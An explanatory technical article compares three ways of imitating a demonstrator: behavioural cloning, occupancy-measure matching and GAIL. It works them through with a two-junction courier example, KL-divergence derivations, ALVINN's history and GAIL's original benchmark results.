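# Copying actions, matching behaviour distributions or recovering a reward: three ways to imitate a human compared

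## Demonstrations, policies and the distributions they produce

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from recordings of a demonstrator, usually a person. It is useful because people can often show how to do things that they could not write down as a program. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the early successes. This small neural network from 1988 learned to turn images directly into driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America. Engineers on a later project in the survey instead used demonstrations to work out how heavily to penalise each kind of terrain for a four-legged robot. The robot then planned its own footsteps to keep the penalty low, a strategy that carried over to different terrains.

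The three methods copy different things about a person's behaviour. Osa and colleagues describe their common aim as choosing the behaviour that minimises D(q, p), where q is the distribution of some chosen features of the person's behaviour, p is the distribution of the same features in the machine's, and D measures the difference. The formula doesn't specify which features to match or how to measure the difference. Behavioural cloning copies the person's action in each situation. Distribution matching tries to make the machine's overall behaviour statistically the same as the person's, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal behind the person's behaviour and pursues it. Comparing the methods requires a few terms and an example small enough to work out by hand.

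### A courier and two junctions

On each trip, a courier turns left or right at a junction, the two roads rejoin, and he turns left or right again at a second junction. Two left turns serve the left side of town completely and two right turns serve the right side completely, while a mixed trip serves neither side completely. He turns left at both junctions on 70% of trips and right at both on the other 30%.

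He is the *demonstrator*, the person whose recorded behaviour a machine is to imitate. Papers usually say "expert", though the person may well make mistakes. The *state*, s, is the situation as the learner's records describe it, here only "first junction" (J1) or "second junction" (J2). Because the roads have rejoined by J2, the state there does not show which way he turned first. The *action*, a, is the choice available at a junction, left (L) or right (R).

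A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). The *dynamics*, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. For the courier they are trivial, since either turn at J1 leads to J2 and either turn at J2 ends the trip. A *trajectory* is one complete run, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), and the number of steps T is the *horizon*, which is 2 here. A *rollout* is a trajectory that the learner produces with its own policy. Unlike recordings, rollouts require somebody to build a simulator or let an untrained policy drive a real van.

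A *reward*, r(s, a), is a number that measures how good an action is in a state, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error to raise its expected return. Imitators generally have no reward to learn from. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), the learner has only a set of the demonstrator's trajectories. It receives no reward signal and cannot ask the demonstrator for more trajectories.

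### Three things one might copy

The simplest distribution is the conditional distribution of actions given states. Counting the courier's turns over many trips gives 70% left and 30% right at both J1 and J2. This describes his choice at each junction, given that he has reached it.

One can instead copy the *occupancy measure*, which records how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there, averaged over his trajectories:

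ρ(s, a) = (1/T) × the sum over steps t of Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Half of the courier's steps happen at each junction, so the four values are 0.35 for a left turn and 0.15 for a right turn at both J1 and J2. Theoretical papers often let trajectories run for ever and give later steps less weight, but the idea is the same. Unlike the conditional distribution, the occupancy measure shows where the demonstrator spends his time. Two drivers might steer identically at any given position and still have very different occupancy measures if, say, one keeps to the middle of the lane while the other weaves about on ice.

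The distribution over whole trajectories is the fullest description of the three. For the courier, it assigns probability 0.7 to LL and 0.3 to RR. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that this is the distribution an imitator should care about. But it is hard to estimate because, as they point out, the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon. Two junctions allow four trips, which a day's records could cover. Twenty junctions allow more than a million, while the occupancy measure for the same route has only forty entries.

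### When one of them fixes the others

The trajectory distribution always determines the occupancy measure and the conditional distribution of actions in each state. Summing the trajectory probabilities at each step gives the occupancy measure, and dividing each action's occupancy by the total for its state gives the conditional distribution. Whether the trajectory distribution can be recovered from these depends on the demonstrator's memory.

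Take first a *memoryless* policy, whose action probabilities depend on the current state alone (the literature says "Markovian"). The probability of a trajectory is then a plain product, with one factor for the starting state, one for each action and one for each move of the world:

P(τ) = p₀(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

Fix the dynamics and the starting state, and the policy determines every trajectory probability, and with them the occupancy measure. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved the link in the other direction. They start from a bookkeeping condition: the visits to a state must equal the trajectories that begin there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Any set of non-negative numbers that meets this condition is the occupancy measure of some memoryless policy, and the policy is

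π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

Ho and Ermon base their method on the theorem, which they restate as Proposition 3.1: each occupancy measure belongs to only one memoryless policy. For demonstrators without memory, the three targets are therefore equivalent, provided that the learner matches its target exactly. The exception is a state that the demonstrator never visits, where the fraction is zero divided by zero and neither the occupancy measure nor the demonstrations determine what to do.

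The equivalence fails for the courier because he has a memory. Applying the formula to his occupancy measure gives a memoryless policy that turns left with probability 0.7 at each junction, independently. This policy has the same conditional action distribution and occupancy measure as the courier, but it produces different trips: 49% are LL, 9% are RR, and the remaining 42% are split evenly between LR and RL, which the courier never takes.

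Syed and colleagues call behaviour like his a *mixed policy*, which draws one memoryless policy at the start and keeps to it until the end. The courier in effect draws "always left" with probability 0.7 and "always right" with probability 0.3. Syed and colleagues prove that every mixed policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected return, which was useful to them because a single memoryless policy is simpler to describe and use. The result holds because the expected return depends on behaviour only through the occupancy measure: it is T times the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a).

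Suppose the courier earns one coin for every left turn. He averages 1.4 coins a trip, and so does the memoryless counterpart. But he comes home with either two coins or none, while the counterpart comes home with exactly one on 42% of its trips. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, object to standard imitation methods on this ground: matching occupancy measures reproduces a person's average result and can lose their attitude to risk. They also show that the loss need not be small or need a long task. In a three-step example of theirs, every memoryless policy has a distribution of returns at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator's, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 3. (The distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift the returns of one distribution to obtain the other.)

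The guarantee about averages covers only rewards that depend on the current state and action. It doesn't cover a reward of one point for serving a side of town completely, because whether a left turn at J2 completes a side depends on the turn at J1, which the state leaves out. Under this reward, the courier scores 1 on every trip and the counterpart averages 0.58.

The example is somewhat contrived, because a more complete record would remove the problem. If the state includes the first turn, so that "J2 after a left" and "J2 after a right" are different states, the courier's second choice depends only on the current state and the one-to-one link holds again. A *history-conditioned* policy, whose action probabilities may depend on earlier states and actions as well as the current state, also solves the problem, without redefining the state. Whether a person counts as "memoryless" therefore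 depends on what the record includes, and in practice it matters how often real records leave out something the person was using.

In robotics, at least, human demonstrators routinely act on more than the current observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls them "inevitably non-Markovian" because, even when they try not to, they draw on earlier observations, private preferences and other things that no sensor recorded. It also notes that widely deployed imitation policies often use only the latest one or two camera frames. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) calls an observation "aliased" when, as at the courier's second junction, different histories look identical but require incompatible actions. A memoryless policy can only average over those histories. There is also evidence that extra history helps. *What Matters in Learning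 from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), a study of tasks that people performed by remote control in simulation and on real robots, found history-dependent models extremely effective at learning from human data.

### Two ways to measure a mismatch

A learner rarely matches its target exactly, so it also matters how one scores a near miss. The usual family of scores comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Write p for the demonstrator's distribution over some set of outcomes x and q for the learner's. Then

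forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) × log( q(x) / p(x) )

*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that forward and reverse KL are named for the order of the two distributions when p is fixed and q is adjusted. Both divergences are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL takes an average weighted by the demonstrator's behaviour, while reverse KL weights it by the learner's.

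Take just two outcomes, an all-left trip and an all-right trip, with the courier's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and consider learners that make the two kinds of trip in other proportions. With natural logarithms the scores are:

| Learner's all-left / all-right trips | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 100% / 0% | infinite | 0.36 |

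The two scores hardly differ for the learner that splits its trips evenly, but they diverge as the right-hand trips disappear. In the third row, the right-hand trips add 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.01), about 1.02, to the forward score, because the courier makes them often and the learner almost never does. The left-hand trips add 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.99), about −0.24, which brings the total down to 0.78. In the last row, the forward score's term for right-hand trips is infinite. The reverse score stays modest because it weights each kind of trip by how often the learner makes it, and this learner never turns right. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives the general result for a mixture of separate components: the reverse KL of keeping a single component is minus the logarithm of its share. The reverse score is therefore 0.36 for all-left and 1.20 for all-right, so a learner that can manage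 only one kind of trip minimises reverse KL by keeping the more common one.

If the two outcomes are instead "unmixed trip" and "mixed trip", the courier's probabilities are 1 and 0, and those of his memoryless counterpart are 0.58 and 0.42. Forward KL is log(1 / 0.58), about 0.54. Reverse KL is infinite, because the learner does something to which the demonstrator gives no probability. Forward KL penalises the learner for missing what the demonstrator does, and reverse KL for doing what he does not. The choice between them matters when the learner has to compromise. With enough data and a learner flexible enough to reach p exactly, it would matter little, because both scores have their minimum at p.

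Recordings are samples from the demonstrator's distribution p, so one can lower forward KL by making the recorded data as probable as possible under the learner's distribution q. Reverse KL needs samples of the learner's behaviour and an estimate of how likely the demonstrator would have been to do the same. Osa and colleagues describe minimising forward KL as relatively easy, but warn that minimising reverse KL is often not straightforward.

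Either score can apply to actions, occupancy measures or trajectories, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between average state-action distributions is never larger than the divergence between trajectory distributions, but it can be much smaller. The courier and his counterpart are close to the worst possible case. Both divergences between their occupancy measures are zero, but between their trajectory distributions the forward KL is 0.61 and the reverse KL is infinite.

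### What each approach needs

Behavioural cloning learns the conditional distribution of actions given the state and needs only demonstrations. Distribution matching usually tries to match the occupancy measure. It needs rollouts as well as demonstrations, because the learner must estimate how often its own policy visits each state. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward that would explain the behaviour. It needs demonstrations and a model of how people choose, such as how reliably a person takes the better of two actions. It usually needs rollouts too, because many of its algorithms run reinforcement learning in an inner loop, as Ho and Ermon note.

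## Copying the action at each step

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as prediction, so it can work from demonstrations alone. The recordings pair each state with the action that the demonstrator took there, and the learner adjusts its policy until it predicts those actions well. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call it the dominant way to imitate from recordings. They attribute this to its simplicity, which lets it use existing tools for supervised learning, the training of models on inputs with known answers. The method also has a mathematical justification, because training a policy to copy single steps already trains it to match whole trajectories.

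### The loss and the training loop

The usual objective is the *log loss*, which measures how much the recorded actions surprise the policy:

log loss = the sum over all recorded steps of log( 1 / π(a | s) )

Here a is the action the demonstrator took in state s. A recorded action adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave it probability 1. It adds 0.36 if the policy gave it 0.7, 4.6 if it gave 0.01, and an infinite amount if it gave zero.

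The training program draws a batch of recorded steps, computes the probability that the current policy gives to each recorded action, and changes the policy's parameters slightly to raise those probabilities. The policy takes no actions of its own during this process, which repeats until the loss stops falling on recordings set aside for checking.

For a policy that is just a table of probabilities, minimising the log loss amounts to counting. The courier turns left on 70% of his visits to the first junction. A policy that turns left with probability x has an average loss there of

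0.7 × log(1/x) + 0.3 × log(1/(1 − x))

If x is the probability the policy gives to "left", the average log loss is 0.69 at x = 0.5, 1.39 at x = 0.99, and lowest, at 0.61, when x is 0.7. A loss that only counted wrong predictions would be lower for always predicting "left", which is right 70% of the time, than for drawing the prediction at random in the courier's own proportions, which is right only 58% of the time. Log loss is lowest for the policy with the courier's proportions because it scores the probabilities themselves.

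### From ALVINN to language models

Researchers usually trace the method to ALVINN, a driving network, although its first version did not imitate a human driver. Pomerleau (*ALVINN*, 1988) trained it on 1,200 artificial road images, each labelled with the correct curve to steer, because it was hard to collect real images of enough different conditions. The network then drove a van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

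Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes a later version trained on a human's driving. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the network learned to output the person's current steering direction from the current image. After about five minutes it could drive by itself, including on parts of the road it had never encountered, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

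However, Pomerleau could not rely on the recordings alone, because a good driver keeps to the middle of the road and the network would never see how to get back there after straying. His software therefore shifted each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the steering for each new position. He also kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced fifteen at a time. He replaced the ten with the lowest error so that a long straight stretch would not make the network forget how to take curves, and another five at random to stop the driver's occasional steering errors from accumulating. ALVINN is good evidence that a network can quickly learn to drive from a person's actions, although Pomerleau's software calculated the examples of recovery instead of recording them from the driver.

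The same loss now trains language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe both pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of good examples as behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics append that token to the text. In robotics, *vision–language–action* policies take in images and written instructions and produce movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, list demonstrations collected across different robots as one source from which robots now learn physical behaviour.

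### Why copying steps matches trajectories

It may seem that a method which looks at one step at a time must miss the shape of the whole trip. The product formula for a trajectory's probability shows why it need not. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for the learner's distribution q this gives

log q(τ) = log p₀(s₁) + Σ log π(a_t | s_t) + Σ log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The demonstrator's distribution p has the same first and third terms, because he starts from the same places and acts in the same world. Only his policy is different. Call it π_D(a_t | h_t), where h_t is the history up to and including the current state, in case he has a memory. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels everything except the actions:

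log p(τ) − log q(τ) = Σ log π_D(a_t | h_t) − Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

Averaging the left-hand side over the demonstrator's trajectories gives the forward KL between the two trajectory distributions. Hence

KL(p ‖ q) = (learner's expected log loss per trajectory) − (demonstrator's own unpredictability)

The last term is the log loss that a perfect copy would still have because the demonstrator's choices are partly random. The learner cannot change this term, so any reduction in the expected log loss reduces the forward KL by the same amount, and the same policy minimises both.

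Ke and colleagues derive this result for a demonstrator without memory, but the cancellation also works for one with memory. Foster and colleagues use the version for a finite set of recordings, in which minimising the log loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded trajectories most probable. They start from this to argue that copying errors need not grow with the length of the task, provided the learner's model can represent the demonstrator.

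The identity also removes the practical obstacle to matching whole trajectories, which are too numerous to estimate one by one. The log loss requires neither their separate probabilities nor any knowledge of the dynamics. Ke and colleagues note that forward KL is the only divergence in the family they study that one can actually measure. (Strictly, recordings reveal it up to the demonstrator's unpredictability, which is enough to compare two policies.)

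Copying steps and matching trajectories therefore have the same ideal target. The methods differ in which mismatches they penalise and in whose states they visit during training. The dynamics cancel from the reverse KL too, as Ke and colleagues show:

KL(q ‖ p) = the average over the learner's trajectories of Σ log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_D(a_t | s_t) )

This formula, which applies to a demonstrator without memory, nearly mirrors the first, but it needs rollouts of the learner and the demonstrator's action probabilities in the states those rollouts reach. Ke and colleagues suggest keeping the demonstrator available to supply these probabilities. Behavioural cloning averages over the demonstrator's states, which are already in the recordings. It therefore gets no correction in states that only the learner reaches, which is the starting point of the dispute over whether small errors grow.

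### What the courier's clone does

Given unlimited recordings of the courier, a memoryless clone learns to turn left 70% of the time at each junction, so it mixes the two sides of town on 42% of its trips. Its log loss is 0.61 at each junction, or 1.22 a trip. The entropy of the courier's own trips is only 0.61, because his first turn always determines his second. The difference, 0.61, is the forward KL between the courier's trips and the clone's.

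More data or longer training would not help, because no memoryless policy has a lower forward KL. Minimising reverse KL would instead produce "always left", which never makes a mixed trip but also never visits the right side of town.

A history-conditioned clone can match the courier at both junctions. At the first it learns the same 70/30 split, and at the second it learns to repeat the first turn with probability 1, so its loss there is zero. Its total loss is 0.61 nats a trip, which equals the entropy of the courier's own choices, so the forward KL is zero. The clone makes 70% all-left trips and 30% all-right trips, as he does. It is trained with the same loss as before and still uses no simulator or reward. A defender of cloning can fairly attribute the mixed trips to the earlier model's lack of memory, though a longer history can also introduce misleading cues.

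Language models already have this kind of memory, since each prediction can depend on all the text that fits in the model's input. They can still be too limited in other ways. A model that cannot represent the demonstrator is called *misspecified*. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples a memoryless model of a history-dependent demonstrator and a small model of all the text on the internet. It proves that when the model is misspecified, log loss can select a poor policy even if the available set contains a good one. The simplest reason is that a policy's loss is infinite if it gives probability zero to a single recorded action, however well it does elsewhere. The paper also shows that the damage can increase with the length of the sequence even when every probability is well above zero. The identity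 still holds in these cases, but it may be that no available policy has a low forward KL, and the policy with the lowest forward KL may not be the one that behaves best.

### When the average of two good actions is a bad one

The courier has only two actions, so a policy can give each its own probability. Steering a real vehicle involves a continuous range of angles, and the simplest approach is to predict one number and penalise the square of the error. Let −1 stand for a full left turn and +1 for a full right turn. The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, which for the courier at the first junction is

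0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4

If a human sometimes takes one road and sometimes another, a clone trained to copy the human's action at each step can steer between them. The human never steers that way, and there may well be a wall between the roads. Ke and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The clone steers between the two and hits the obstacle.

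Squared error is in fact a special case of log loss. Suppose the policy's distribution over steering angles is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and a fixed spread σ. Its log loss for a recorded angle a is

(a − μ)² / (2σ²) + a constant

so minimising log loss means minimising squared error. The single hump of the Gaussian is what causes the trouble. Letting the policy learn its own spread doesn't remove it: the best Gaussian for the courier's first turn has a standard deviation of 0.92, but its most probable angle is still −0.4.

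One remedy is to divide the range of angles into bins and give each bin its own probability, as a language model does with tokens. ALVINN's row of output units worked somewhat like this. Pomerleau reported that at a fork the 1988 network might produce two very different directions, one for each road. The van took the direction of the most active unit, so the network did not have to blend the two. But the choice often swung back and forth from one image to the next, and the van followed the road inaccurately. This happened because the network chose afresh for each image, as the courier's memoryless clone does, even though each direction was sensible by itself.

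Many robot policies now use *diffusion*, which builds an action in stages. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded action, and a network learns to estimate that noise from the state and the noisy action. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time. The network still minimises squared error and so still predicts an average, but this does less harm because the average depends on the noisy action as well as the state. At first, the estimates point towards a blend of left and right. Once chance has brought the half-formed action closer to a left turn, the network treats it as a noisy left turn, and the remaining stages complete it. A different random start can end in a right turn. *Flow matching*, a related method, learns how to move random noise towards the recorded actions. *MARS Policy* (2026) illustrates a flow-matching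 policy that recovers several workable paths and matches the variety in the demonstrations.

These policies often perform better than ones that predict a single action, but variety may not be the main reason. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested the components of these methods on 28 common behavioural cloning benchmarks. They found that the combination of adding noise and computing the action in several supervised steps mattered most. A simple two-step policy that did both performed as well as the flow-based ones. Averaging left and right at a fork is still unsafe, but these benchmark results suggest that such forks are less common than the usual explanation implies. *MARS Policy* is based on a similar observation, that robots need varied actions only at certain points in a task. Its policy varies its actions at ambiguous decisions, is deterministic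 elsewhere, and learns faster than the fully random baseline. The courier's history-conditioned clone would need variety only at the first junction, since the second turn follows from the first.

### The advantages claimed for cloning

The most practical advantage is that training needs no environment. This matters a great deal for physical robots because, as Gao and colleagues point out, real attempts take time, equipment, energy and often human supervision, and a failed attempt may break something. Testing still requires an environment, so Pomerleau had to take the van out to find out whether it could drive.

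Cloning also has no learned reward for the policy to exploit. Training a policy to maximise a learned reward favours actions with high scores, including those that score high only because the reward model is wrong. A clone can lower its loss only by giving more probability to what the demonstrator did. It may memorise its recordings, but testing it on new ones will reveal that. The optimisation is also simpler, because there is one quantity to minimise and no opponent whose behaviour changes during training. Rohatgi and colleagues note that ordinary gradient methods can solve the log-loss problem efficiently for models that are linear in a fixed set of features. Deep networks have no such guarantee, though engineers do train very large ones on this loss.

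The third advantage is that log loss preserves the demonstrator's randomness. If he turns left 70% of the time, the best policy does too, while a method that looks for the single best action would always turn the same way. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for learning the distribution of trajectories covers demonstrators whose actions vary randomly, as long as the learner's set of policies includes theirs. But log loss treats deliberate choices and slips alike, so an ideal clone also repeats the demonstrator's mistakes as often as he makes them.

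## Matching how often the demonstrator does what

A driver trained by behavioural cloning gets no correction when it drifts onto a verge where the demonstrator never drove. Distribution matching compares the demonstrations with the learner's own rollouts, so time spent on the verge counts as a mismatch. The learner can try different actions there and keep the ones that bring it back to the road, even though nobody demonstrated the recovery. Ho and Ermon describe their method as exploring at random to find which actions bring its occupancy measure closer to the demonstrator's.

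The case for matching is that a learner should be judged on the states it reaches itself. To see what cloning leaves out, write ρ_E for the demonstrator's occupancy measure (E for "expert", since D will soon stand for something else) and ρ_π for the learner's. Let ρ(s) be the share of time spent in state s. The forward KL between the two occupancy measures then splits into two parts:

KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) = KL(ρ_E(s) ‖ ρ_π(s)) + the average over the demonstrator's states of KL(π_E(a | s) ‖ π(a | s))

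The first part compares how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state, and the second compares the actions they take there. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, point out that cloning minimises only the second part. They suggest that the first matters more in common tasks, because the reward usually depends more on the state than on the action. Reverse KL splits the same way but averages the action mismatch over the learner's states. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, give this as one reason to prefer reverse KL.

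Cloning does indirectly limit the first part, the mismatch in states. For a memoryless demonstrator, the results in the previous sections imply that this mismatch is at most T − 1 times the average mismatch in actions. That limit is strict for a trip with two junctions, but over a thousand steps it allows a small error in the actions to become a large error in the states.

### Matching chosen averages

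Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed an early form of matching, *feature-expectation matching*, in 2004. An engineer chooses some features f₁, …, f_d, which are numbers that one can compute for any state and action, such as speed or distance from the kerb. The learner then looks for a policy whose average feature totals per trajectory equal the demonstrator's. As Ho and Ermon present it, the method minimises

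‖ E_π[f] − E_E[f] ‖

which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the learner's list of averages and the demonstrator's.

This works even when nobody knows the demonstrator's reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w₁f₁ + … + w_d f_d, and the weight vector has length at most 1. Then the learner's expected return differs from the demonstrator's by at most the distance above. A learner that brings this distance to zero has the same expected return as the demonstrator under every such reward.

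The weakness is that the result depends on the choice of features. Suppose the only feature is the number of left turns, and the courier averages 1.4 a trip. A policy that always turns left at the first junction and turns left 40% of the time at the second also averages 1.4, so it matches him even though it never turns right at the first junction, as he sometimes does. Matching four features, one for each turn at each junction, would rule this policy out and amount to matching the whole occupancy measure. But nobody can list a feature for every situation a robot might meet, and Ho and Ermon note that methods of this type generally fail to reproduce the demonstrator unless someone designs the features very carefully.

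Matching the recorded frequency of every state and action exactly would not work either. In a large environment, a finite set of recordings leaves out almost everything the demonstrator might have done, and a learner that matched the recordings exactly would never do any of those things. To avoid this, Ho and Ermon trained a classifier to find the differences between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's.

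### The GAIL training loop

Their method is *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy produces behaviour and the *discriminator*, D(s, a), estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. Both networks start with random parameters, and training repeats the following steps:

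1. Collect rollouts. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train the discriminator. The program adjusts D to raise the average of log D(s, a) over the demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the rollouts.
3. Compute rewards. Each pair in the rollouts earns r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is larger the more the pair resembles the demonstrator's behaviour.
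4. Update the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly to raise its expected total reward.
5. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

The policy learns to recover from mistakes because of the total in the fourth step. An action on the verge may bring little reward by itself, but the update still makes it more likely if it leads back to states with high rewards. For this step, Ho and Ermon used *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. They also included an optional bonus for randomness in the policy, but set it to zero in all but one task.

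Papers on this subject differ in which class the discriminator's output, D, refers to. For Ho and Ermon, D is the probability that a pair came from the learner, so they train the policy to lower log D, which is the same as the reward above once the labels are swapped. Ghasemipour and colleagues use D for the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator, as here. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019), the discriminator's target output for the demonstrator is 0 in the text but 1 in a diagram caption. A programmer who took the classifier from one paper and the reward from another could reward the learner for behaving unlike the demonstrator.

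The reward formula varies too. Ghasemipour and colleagues give GAIL's reward as log D rather than −log(1 − D). Both rise with D, but log D is always negative and −log(1 − D) is always positive. The sign can matter a good deal when the learner's behaviour affects how long a trajectory lasts. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate methods and calls only the positive version GAIL.

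### What the discriminator learns

Hold the policy fixed and consider a single state-action pair. Its contribution to the discriminator's objective is

ρ_E × log D + ρ_π × log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D), and hence

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The best possible discriminator therefore outputs ½ wherever the learner and the demonstrator do something equally often, more where the demonstrator does it more, and less where the learner does. Here is what it would output for memoryless learners that imitate the courier and turn left equally often at both junctions:

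| Learner's left turns | D* for left | D* for right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.39 |

Turning left earns more while the learner does it too rarely, and turning right earns more once the learner overshoots. The reward corrects the current policy, so it goes out of date as the policy changes. If the learner in the first row maximised its reward without limit, it would turn left every time. A new discriminator would then give right turns a D of 1 and an infinite reward, and the learner would switch to turning right every time. More generally, Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that a discriminator's reward can quickly become invalid if the policy follows it too greedily. This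 is why GAIL needs small policy updates.

The *logit* of a probability D is log(D / (1 − D)), the raw number that a classifier network usually produces before converting it into a probability. At D* it is

ℓ = log(ρ_E / ρ_π)

the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's frequency and the learner's, or the *log density ratio*. For the learner in the first row, ℓ is 0.34 for a left turn and −0.51 for a right turn. Arenz and Neumann add that the classifier must give the two classes equal weight in training. If it saw twice as many demonstrated pairs as learner pairs, every logit would be too high by log 2, or 0.69. They also explain why a classifier is a good tool for the job. One can compute the ratio from the two densities but cannot recover the densities from the ratio, so the ratio is the easier thing to learn.

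Putting D* back into the objective shows what the policy is minimising. Let m be the average of the two occupancy measures, (ρ_E + ρ_π) / 2. Then the objective becomes

Σ ρ_E × log( ρ_E / 2m ) + Σ ρ_π × log( ρ_π / 2m ) = KL(ρ_E ‖ m) + KL(ρ_π ‖ m) − 2 log 2

Half the sum of the two KL terms is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (Ho and Ermon leave out the half). This divergence is zero when the occupancy measures agree and never exceeds log 2, even if the learner does things the demonstrator never does. The discriminator maximizes the objective and the policy minimizes that maximum, which is smallest when the two occupancy measures are equal.

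The derivation assumes a perfect discriminator. Ke and colleagues show that a trained one gives only a lower bound on the divergence, so a weak discriminator makes the learner look closer to the demonstrator than it is. Arenz and Neumann note that the convergence proof for adversarial networks also assumes the discriminator is trained fully before each small policy update. In practice, it gets only a small update each time, because a discriminator that is too good leaves the policy with almost no gradient.

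### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure with 17 motor controls run. Each task had a known reward, which they used to train the demonstrators and to score the imitators but hid from the imitators during training. The demonstrators were policies trained by TRPO, with no people involved. One demonstration trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average scores for some of the tasks, where higher is better:

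| Task | Demonstration trajectories | Demonstrator | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 |
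| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.09 | −10.97 | not reported | −67.23 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.09 | −4.76 | not reported | −8.25 |

GAIL's advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce. With four trajectories, about 200 recorded state-action pairs, it equalled the demonstrator on Hopper, while the cloned policy barely moved. With 25 trajectories, cloning did almost as well as GAIL. Feature matching also did well on Hopper, but on Ant it was worse than choosing actions at random, which scored about −70. Reacher, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, was the one task on which cloning did better than GAIL with four trajectories. A small bonus for randomness improved GAIL's score there only to −32.

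GAIL needed few demonstrations partly because it gathered so much experience in the simulator. On Hopper, it took 25 million simulator steps (500 rounds of 50,000) to learn from those 200 pairs, and on Humanoid it took 75 million. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to the experience TRPO needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward. They suggest starting GAIL from a cloned policy to save time.

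These results are good evidence that matching can work with few demonstrations in a simulator. They are weaker evidence about imitating people, because the demonstrators were memoryless networks, which the learner could copy exactly, and the scores measure how well the imitator did the task, regardless of whether it used the demonstrator's approach. Some of the comparisons are also noisy. On another task, Walker, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories and only 1,264 with 18, although more data should have helped.

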